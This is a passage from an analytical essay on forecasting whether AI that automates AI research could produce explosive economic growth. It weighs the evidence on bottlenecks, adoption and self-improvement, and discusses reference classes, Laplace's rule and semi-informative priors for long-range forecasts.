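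The 25-fold rate can't continue for long, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to reach the limits of power supply within a decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it has matched human effort. At that rate, it would still grow about ten-million-fold in ten years.

### Whether AI can do a researcher's work

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. According to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), the tasks that leading models could do, measured by how long a person would need, grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours early in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, adds that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

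A job involves more than such pieces, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the tests use self-contained problems with quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same unevenness in the companies' own reports. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Its model Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That suggests some skill at choosing what to do next, although Anthropic has an interest in the result.

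If AI can do most of a researcher's work but not all of it, the gain may be surprisingly small. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models AI's effect on a field of research using the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Suppose a chemist spends 80% of her time on calculation and reading, and 20% running experiments. An AI that does the calculation and reading instantly makes her at most five times as productive. To make her a hundred times as productive, it would also have to cut her time on experiments by 95%.

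### From research to technology

More research brings a less than proportional increase in progress. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort, and people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which they take as evidence that technological growth may slow.

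MacAskill and Moorhouse include both problems in their model and conclude that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If research effort grew by 4% a year for a century, it would end up about fifty times as large. Doing the same research in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as many researchers at every stage, or 500 times today's number at the end. By comparison, a halving of research productivity every 13 years is a modest obstacle, since growth in research effort of only 5.5% a year offsets it. If AI research effort grew fivefold a year, the model would give more than three hundred years of progress in the decade.

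Faster growth could also fund more research, which could speed up growth further. Tom Davidson made this argument for explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. In the cycle Kremer described, more people have more ideas, and better ideas feed more people. Davidson argued that this cycle broke down around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers to run AI researchers even if its population is shrinking.

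Davidson also examined models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the last century. In those models, growth is steady partly because each extra machine adds less than the one before. For example, a haulage firm with five drivers gains little from a tenth lorry. If lorries drive themselves, the tenth can be as useful as the first, and the firm can use its profits to buy an eleventh. When Davidson changed the models so that machines could replace workers very effectively, they typically predicted explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

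He and three economists have since shown that the cycle makes growth explosive if the feedback from better technology and from higher output outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026). In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. As with Roodman's equation, the infinity means the model stops describing the world at some point, but growth could become very fast before then.

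Improving software is only one way AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining the acceleration at about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip designs and about 80% for building more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the two higher ones are for approaches that require people to build factories.

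### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the most careful argument that physical and human limits will hold growth back. He writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that remain slow "weak links". People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s had, but their productivity has grown by far less.

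His argument depends on how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. Imagine a firm with ten equally important tasks, and suppose that

1/output = the average, over all tasks, of 1/(amount of the task done)

If the firm does one unit of each task, it produces one unit of output. If machines then do a million units of each of nine tasks, while people still do one unit of the tenth, nine of the ten fractions shrink almost to zero. The average falls to about a tenth, so output rises to about ten. Improving the machines further makes almost no difference. But if machines could do 99% of the tasks, the limit on output would be a hundred, and if they could do all of them, there would be no limit.

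*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to American data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, automation has caused most of modern growth without making it explosive. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

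These dates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms automated in which year by asking ChatGPT, which they call a heroic measurement. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, manufacturers have learned to make televisions cheaply, but nobody has found a similar way to provide teaching and nursing. People still want teaching and nursing, so they spend a growing share of their income on these and other things that improve slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As a result, rapid progress in one industry adds less and less to overall growth as that industry's share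 of spending shrinks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance so far that a decade would contain a century of progress even if medicine made none. This is a workable way to count discoveries, but it doesn't answer Jones's point that people can't make up for missing medicine with more mathematics.

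MacAskill and Moorhouse's better reply is that abundant thinking makes scarce equipment more useful. If laboratories were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing and analysing the best experiments. Investors would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. To allow for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort must rise 10,000-fold, rather than the roughly 1,000-fold given by their simple model. Even their conservative scenario exceeds that requirement a thousand times over. But the allowance is a guess, and for some research no amount of thinking is enough. For example, doctors may have to wait five years to learn whether a drug helps patients survive that long.

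The two sides disagree most about when AI will take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do the last weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak and agreed with much of his reasoning in a post titled *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). But in Jones's fastest scenario growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

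### Small gains and slow adoption

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less than any of them over the next decade. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he estimated that within ten years firms would find AI worth using for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, by value, and that it would make those tasks about 14% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66%, or less than 0.1% a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

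Even at the higher figure, growth would rise only from about 2% to 2.7%. But both estimates measure the effect of firms using AI for existing work. Acemoglu took his savings from early experiments with chatbots and limited his forecast to ten years, and Fisher and Severini note that he doubted whether anyone could forecast AI's effect on research beyond that. His calculation is a good reason to expect modest gains from the AI of 2023, but it leaves out what would happen if AI took over research.

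The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the argument on different grounds. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Companies may improve their models within months, but adoption requires users to learn new habits, firms to reorganise and regulators to decide what to allow. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electric motors in factories, and to take longest where mistakes could kill people.

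Some features of AI should speed its adoption. Firms can use AI on computers they already own, much as lorries could use existing streets. And only a few companies, all of them eager, have to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit the effect on world output, and it could slow AI itself if AI companies earned too little from customers to buy new chips. Politics may also slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

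So far adoption looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, fewer than 4% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9% did in mid-2025. The figure rose to about 18% when the bureau broadened its question to cover any part of the business, and it has risen since. Effects are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

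These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the economy by now. They are weak evidence about the next twenty years, since factory owners in 1900 would have given similar answers about electric motors. They are even weaker evidence about research inside AI companies.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by Davidson and his co-authors in World Commerce Review, calls the possibility of an intelligence explosion "a question of parameters". An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI improves AI. The parameters are numbers that companies could in principle measure, but the companies' claims are hard to compare because people use the term "recursive self-improvement" so differently. Some use it whenever AI helps with AI research, and others only when AI does all of it. METR,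 an organisation that measures AI's abilities, complains about this confusion in *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, according to company figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Cunningham and colleagues also report that each engineer contributes about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that staff believe AI makes them about four times as productive. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

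Beliefs about productivity can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are no better as a measure, since a programmer with an AI assistant may write more code than the task needs.

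Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large the gain would have to be for AI progress to speed up by itself, without more people or computers. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Their condition is roughly

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both tripled each year. They also estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points, so the last term is 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed about 0.15.

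Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive. Better research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point, and the cycle repeats. If each point raises research productivity by more than 15%, progress speeds up. If each point raises it by only 9%, the first point leads to just over half a point, then about a third, and the effect dies away.

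The actual figure seems to be 9% at most. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Even four times is probably too high, and research depends on computers for experiments as well as on engineers' work.

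Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger gain from the most recent ones. They also say they have almost no direct evidence for the most important number, so the 9% figure is not a measurement.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, which points the same way. If its engineers are doing close to four times as much work, progress has not risen in proportion, as one would expect if experiments, computing power or human judgement were bottlenecks.

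The acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and those are the skills that help it improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly in these areas while its usefulness in hospitals or building sites rose slowly. The acceleration could also end once the easy improvements run out. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, a perfect version would run only twice as fast.

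### What people expect

Forecasts about advanced AI vary enormously, partly because people answer different questions. The table draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, two surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and an older survey of growth experts that Davidson describes for Open Philanthropy.

| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Even chance by 2047 |
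| AI researchers | When will machines be able to do every occupation? | Even chance by 2116 |
| AI experts | Will effective computing power be growing three times as fast by 2029? | 20% |
| Superforecasters | Will effective computing power be growing three times as fast by 2029? | 8% |
| Growth experts | How fast will world income per person grow until 2100? | 2.1% a year |
| Business executives | How much will AI raise your firm's productivity in three years? | 1.4% in total |

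AI researchers' forecast for when machines could do every occupation is 69 years later than their forecast for when machines could do every task. The two forecasts can hardly both be right. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Researchers who think about particular jobs may notice obstacles that they overlook when they think about tasks in general. They may also find it hard to imagine a world without surgeons or AI researchers.

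All of the growth experts thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year, though they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Davidson points out that the organisers had shown them growth data only for 1900 to 2000 and told them nothing about earlier acceleration or advanced AI. This in effect made the steadiest century on record their reference class. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what economists would say if asked directly about AI.

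People who study AI's development closely often expect much more. Around 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 50% chance that by 2050 there would be AI that would make world output grow by 20–30% a year. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts need as much scrutiny as the economists', because people who choose to work on advanced AI are more likely to have found it plausible from the start, and Clark's company profits from such expectations.

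Much of the public also expects AI to cause disruption. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of AI experts. But someone can expect AI to replace many workers without expecting it to change the rate of economic growth.

### How views of history shape the debate

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think disagreements about AI's future come more from people's beliefs about history than from technical knowledge. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, while weak skeptics make such forecasts but dispute the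 rate of growth or the model to use. The camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technological growth will speed up, stay steady or slow down.

Their history of the transformationalists begins with the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that coal output kept doubling and based a "Law of Acceleration" on this, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. In his version of the idea, Kurzweil admits that each technology eventually levels off but claims that a new one always takes over, so that progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

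His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks this growth is the steep middle of an S-shaped curve that will flatten. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to the spread of the internet and predicted that it would level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put the share in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis expected a trend to end and Adams expected one to continue, but both relied on the shape of a curve instead of its causes.

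Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. They say transformationalists have to believe that non-biological intelligence is possible, that the pattern of history stays the same over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This describes Kurzweil better than it does Davidson or MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose argument depends on machines doing researchers' work, whether or not philosophers would call those machines intelligent. They also don't have to assume a law of history, because they identify a particular cause that would change the growth rate.

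People who expect steady growth need to justify that expectation as much as those who expect acceleration or stagnation, even though steady growth may feel like the default because people have lived with it. In Fisher and Severini's scheme, growth stays steady only if new ideas overcome bottlenecks exactly as fast as new bottlenecks appear.

Fisher and Severini also say that the questions dividing the camps are not open to scientific proof. That is true of the very long run, but Cunningham and colleagues have turned one of those questions, whether AI progress is self-reinforcing, into a number that AI companies could measure.

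### Telling an argument from the fallacy

Sceptics of transformative AI commit the end-of-history fallacy when they say only that growth has always been about 2% a year, rather than naming a bottleneck and explaining why AI won't remove it by a given date. The claim about growth is also false, since output per person has grown at that rate for only about 150 years, and only in the richest countries.

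It is harder to tell a reasoned forecast from the fallacy when someone uses the historical record as evidence. American growth stayed near 2% while electricity, cars and computers spread, so a sceptic may say that AI will probably make no more difference to growth than they did. The comparison is a reason for doubt, since those technologies also changed daily life. But it holds only if AI, like them, will need people to run it and to invent its successors, and the whole case for explosive growth is that it may not. The sceptic therefore has to identify a bottleneck that explains why AI will continue to need people.

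The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) passes this test. It accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly and uses Jones's weak links to explain why economic growth won't keep up. Its forecast also covers about as long a period as the argument can support. Using weak links to rule out explosive growth before 2100 would claim more than Jones and Tonetti do, since in their faster scenario AI removes the last weak links around 2060.

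Jones begins with the 150 years of 2% growth and then says it is "distinctly possible" that AI will speed growth up. He treats the record as evidence about how economies usually work and looks for what could change that pattern. Acemoglu also avoids the fallacy, as long as readers remember that his forecast covers ten years of AI used for existing tasks.

Many long-range economic projections do worse. Davidson reviewed several papers that project world output to 2100, and most assumed that technology would advance at a constant rate. An economist may reasonably do this to keep a climate model simple. But if she presents the result as a forecast, she has assumed an answer to the most important question, which is how fast technology will advance.

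Critics who object only that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record are repeating the end-of-history fallacy. In 1700 the world economy was growing by about 0.2% a year, and a critic could have dismissed growth of 3% on the same grounds, yet growth reached that rate more than two centuries later. Critics have a much better case when they argue that nobody can build factories and power stations fast enough for 30% growth, because anyone can check how long construction takes and whether robots could speed it up.

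A sceptic can name a mechanism and still be wrong. Modis argued that everything under competition eventually reaches a limit, but he couldn't work out from that where the limit was. For a sceptic's forecast to hold, the bottleneck it relies on has to be strong enough to produce the predicted result and last as long as the forecast does.

Optimists can fail the same test. Fisher and Severini quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing a future "as 'unimaginably great' as it is 'unstoppable'" because technological progress follows an exponential curve. He too extends a trend without saying what will sustain it. The blogger who expects 30% growth by 2040 makes a bolder prediction but supports it better. He says which of Jones's assumptions he rejects, and he will have been wrong if machines are still doing only a small share of the economy's work in the late 2030s.

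## How a forecaster can correct for the fallacy

An economist forecasting world output in 2100 must give a figure, even if she can't tell whether Jones's weak links will hold growth back for ten years or a hundred. To guard against treating the present as final, she can test her forecasting rule on past dates, compare the present with several sets of past cases, assign an explicit probability to a change in the growth rate, and leave room for inventions that nobody can yet describe.

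### Testing a rule on past dates

A forecaster can backtest a rule by applying it to what had happened by an earlier date and comparing the forecast with what came next. The simplest rule for world output is that growth will continue at its latest rate. The table applies this rule to Maddison's figures and to Roodman's figure for 2019. The 1870 forecast, for example, assumes that growth will continue until 1913 at its 1820–1870 rate.

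| Forecast made in | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1700 | $330 billion | $371 billion | 1.1 |
| 1700 | 1820 | $470 billion | $694 billion | 1.5 |
| 1820 | 1870 | $900 billion | $1.1 trillion | 1.2 |
| 1870 | 1913 | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion | 1.6 |
| 1913 | 1950 | $5.9 trillion | $5.3 trillion | 0.9 |
| 1950 | 1973 | $8.1 trillion | $16 trillion | 2.0 |
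| 1973 | 2019 | $145 trillion | $74 trillion | 0.5 |

The forecasts are too low five times and too high twice. The largest errors come from the two most recent dates. A forecaster in 1950 would have extrapolated from a period of two world wars and a depression, and one in 1973 from the post-war boom.

Errors also grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Someone in 1950 who extended the average growth of the previous eighty years to 2019 would have forecast about $21 trillion, less than a third of the actual figure. That forecast covered 69 years, and 2100 is 74 years away, so an economist who uses the same rule today to forecast 2100 could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four.

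Seven results are too few to show how often the rule fails, and people in 1870 did not have Maddison's figures. Anyone who chooses a rule now also knows what happened and can adjust the rule until it fits.

### Using several reference classes

People who take the outside view can still disagree completely if they choose different reference classes. *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, said that comparison with the past made it quite likely that the coming century would be much like the present. One commenter replied that this was the odd prediction, because growth has sped up. He said that if current growth merely continued, the world would be more than thirty times richer by 2100, and that conditions could stay the same only if progress collapsed.

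The first writer answered that human experience had not fundamentally changed since the Roman Empire. The commenter replied that, among other changes, income per person had risen twentyfold and life expectancy had tripled. Neither persuaded the other, and the first writer said they were playing "reference class tennis", in which each person answers the other's comparison with a different one.

The commenter suggested combining many ways of dividing up the past and giving less weight to any that need special exceptions. A class of "fundamental changes" that includes farming but leaves out industry would get little weight, because nobody would define the class that way without a particular conclusion in mind.

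The right weights also depend on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) weighs the 150 years of steady 2% growth against the much longer record of acceleration. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight to the longer record for more distant dates.

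This is sensible, but the forecaster still has to judge what the weights should be. Reference classes also overlap. The industrial revolution appears in nearly every class that contains a large change, so five classes that point to faster growth may amount to one piece of evidence.

### World output in 2100

Suppose the economist weighs the past cases and settles on three possibilities for 2026 to 2100. The probabilities are only illustrative.

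| Growth | Probability | Output in 2100, as a multiple of today's | Probability × output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 70% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5% a year throughout | 20% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2% a year until 2050, then 20% | 10% | about 14,600 | 1,464 |

The median is 4.3, meaning that output is as likely to be above 4.3 as below it. She would have forecast the same figure if she had never considered a change in the growth rate. The mean, which is the sum of the last column, is about 1,470.

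If the forecaster published only the median, her readers could not tell that she saw a one-in-ten chance of a completely different world. If she published only the mean, they would think she expected output to grow more than a thousandfold, when she sees a 90% chance that it will grow less than fivefold. A town planning its water supply can mostly work from the median. An investor who will own a fixed share of the world economy has to consider the mean, because the small chance of enormous output accounts for most of the share's expected value.

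The fast-growth case, which she knows least about, supplies 99.8% of the mean. If fast growth began in 2060 instead of 2050, the mean would fall to about 290. If it began in 2050 but lasted only ten years before growth returned to 2%, output would be 22 times today's and the mean would be 5.5. Neither change affects the median. So she should report the mean with the assumptions behind it, and never rely on it alone.

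She could also average the number of times output doubles. Output doubles about 2.1, 0.5 and 13.8 times in the three cases, and the average weighted by probability is about three doublings, or an eightfold rise. This method makes sense if she thinks each doubling of income improves people's lives by about the same amount. Fast growth still supplies nearly half of this average but no longer dominates it.

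Researchers disagree about how likely fast growth is. In a summary of his work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson put at least 10% on AI causing explosive growth this century. He gave human-level AI a more than 30% chance of arriving early enough, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, puts the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even. It also warns against high confidence, because the prediction applies economic models to conditions in which no one has seen them work. At even odds, a tiny change in the probabilities would move the median from 4.3 to 14,600.

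### The chance of a new growth mode

The economist could base her probability on how often the growth mode has changed before. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

In the hundred centuries since farming began, the growth mode has changed once, from farming to industry. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a chance of (1 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 2%, that it will change again in the next century. With 74 years left until 2100, the chance by then is about 1.5%.

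She could instead count doublings of output. In the growth modes that Hanson describes, output grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode took over. Eight doublings multiply output by 256, so she might give a change a one-in-eight chance in each doubling. If output doubles three times by 2100, the chance of at least one change is

1 − (7/8)³ = 33%

Three doublings would require growth of nearly 3% a year, close to the recent rate. Growth of 2% a year would produce only about two doublings, and the chance would be about 25%.

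Most of the gap between 1.5% and 33% comes from whether the forecaster counts centuries or doublings. If she applies Laplace's rule to the fifteen or sixteen doublings since 10,000 BCE, again with one change of mode, she gets an 11 or 12% chance of another change for each doubling.

DeBoer and Alexander disagreed over much the same choice, between counting centuries and counting doublings of economic output. Counting centuries would make sense if growth modes changed because of events that are equally likely in any century, such as a lucky shift in the climate. But if the changes come from discoveries, and a larger economy produces more of them, it makes sense to count doublings. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on past doubling times, counts one doubling in the thousand years after the year 1 and four in less than a century after 1900.

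The historical evidence favours measuring time in doublings rather than centuries. Hanson estimates that hunting lasted about 20,000 centuries. If the chance of a change were the same in every century, and hunting lasted about as long as expected, there would have been only about a 0.5% chance of another change within the next 100 centuries. Measured in doublings, hunting and farming lasted about equally long. This evidence is limited, though, because only two modes have ended.

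Even the one-in-eight figure could be too low or too high. It comes from treating a new mode as equally likely in every doubling. But Hanson writes in a blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, that by the number of doublings the world is "already overdue for another transition". If modes tend to end after about eight doublings, the chance is now higher than one in eight. But the lack of a new mode so far may instead mean that the pattern was a coincidence. Hanson adds that past transitions took about a quarter of the old doubling time, and he thinks the next could take about five years. In that case, a forecaster who waited to see growth speed up would have little warning.

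### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, works through the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns only how much time, labour and computing power researchers have used, and that they have not yet succeeded. He asks what probability of success she should give in 2021.

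If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten years. The ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson's solution is to choose the chance of success in the first trial from experience with similar projects. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next trial is

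1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2, while Davidson's central choice is 300. With that choice, the annual chance after 64 years of failure is 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%. The 64 failures hardly change the estimate, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. A very low forecast therefore has to come from an initial belief that AGI is extremely hard to build.

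Davidson chose 300 after looking at several reference classes. One is a list of eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, after a median of 75 years. He adjusts for the failures this list leaves out. Another class is notable open conjectures in mathematics, which each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he thinks this class is the least relevant. He calls all these arguments fairly weak.

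Like the economist choosing between centuries and doublings, he must then choose what to count. Counting years gives a 4% chance by 2036, counting growth in research labour gives 8%, and counting growth in computing power gives 15%. He also considers starting the count in 5000 BCE, since people have always tried to save themselves work. If every year counts equally, the thousands of years of failure lower the chance to about 0.2%. But ancient years contained far less innovation. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the whole period before 1956 equals only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance is between 1% and 7%.

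His final estimate combines the three ways of counting, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and, as Karnofsky reported, 20% by 2100. These numbers don't work as forecasts in 2026, because Davidson deliberately left out everything about what AI systems could do, and they can now do far more than in 2021. His work is still useful because a reader can change any of his assumptions and see how much the estimate changes.

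A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI would be. Davidson replies to such objections that the trials need not be real, because they are a way to spread probability over how much work AGI might take. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its annual probability of AGI was within a factor of two of his main model's. This answers the complaint about trials, but not the worry that the result depends on N, which he had to choose largely by judgement.

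### Inventions nobody can describe

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who predicted it would already have it. The blog post *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this argument against people who make plans for humanity's distant future.

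Popper said his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. It still allows predictions that something will happen under given conditions. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relied on this distinction in replies that the post describes. He said that astronomers and climate scientists already make some long-range predictions, and that forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree. People can say what would follow if computing kept getting cheaper, just as they can say what would follow if emissions kept rising.

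The post answers that climate forecasts rely on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts rely on trends, which can stop. The distinction is real but less sharp than the post suggests. Climate scientists can use physics to calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not how much people will emit in 2080. Those emissions depend partly on future inventions, so climate scientists publish several scenarios. The post also calls it nonsense to predict that AGI will arrive within fifty years. But anyone who is sure that it won't is also predicting what people will learn.

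Popper's argument shows that a list of expected inventions will always be incomplete, but it doesn't support forecasts of little change. A forecaster in 1952 could have described computers in some detail, but hardly genetic engineering, because nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953. She could still have expected biologists to discover something important by 2026. Popper himself complained that a believer in laws of history "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change", which is close to the end-of-history fallacy.

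A forecaster can leave room for such discoveries by giving some probability to outcomes outside all her scenarios. People tend to give these outcomes too little. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people estimated how often various faults stop a car from starting. Those who saw a full list put about 8% on "all other problems". Another group, whose list left out several common causes, put 14% on that entry, though the missing causes should have raised it to about 47%.

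The economist could set aside 5% for growth outside the range of her three cases, but she can only guess at the right amount. The allowance also doesn't help anyone decide what to prepare for. It should cover unpleasant surprises as well as useful inventions.

### Whether these corrections improve forecasts

Psychologists have found that people judge better when they consider how they might be wrong. In a 1980 study, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. Writing down reasons against their answers made people less overconfident, but writing down reasons in favour made no difference. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about it. Their bias shrank when they were asked to consider how they would have judged a study with the opposite result, but not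 when they were asked to be fair.

Imagining alternatives can also fail to correct a forecast. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten as evidence that the alternatives were unlikely. So an economist who struggles to list ten ways the future could be different may become more confident in a familiar one. Even when Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to imagine a piece of work going badly, people still based their predicted finishing times almost entirely on their hopeful plans.

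Reference classes help most when people apply them directly to the forecast. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish a computer assignment. About 30% of those given no special instructions met their own prediction, compared with just under 40% of those who first recalled how long earlier assignments had taken, and 60% of those who also had to connect those memories with the present task. Later researchers compared several forecasting methods on records of real projects, mostly in construction, and found that forecasts of cost and time were most accurate when based on the outcomes of similar projects.

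In the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock and his colleagues ran for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The training covered comparison classes and several other techniques, so the result doesn't show how much comparison classes contributed.

All this evidence concerns questions that people could check within months or a few years. A builder planning a railway can also look up dozens of finished railways, while an economist forecasting a new growth mode has only two past changes to compare it with. Based on these studies, considering alternatives and using reference classes probably reduce overconfidence, but nobody has shown that they improve forecasts for 2100.

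### Correcting too far

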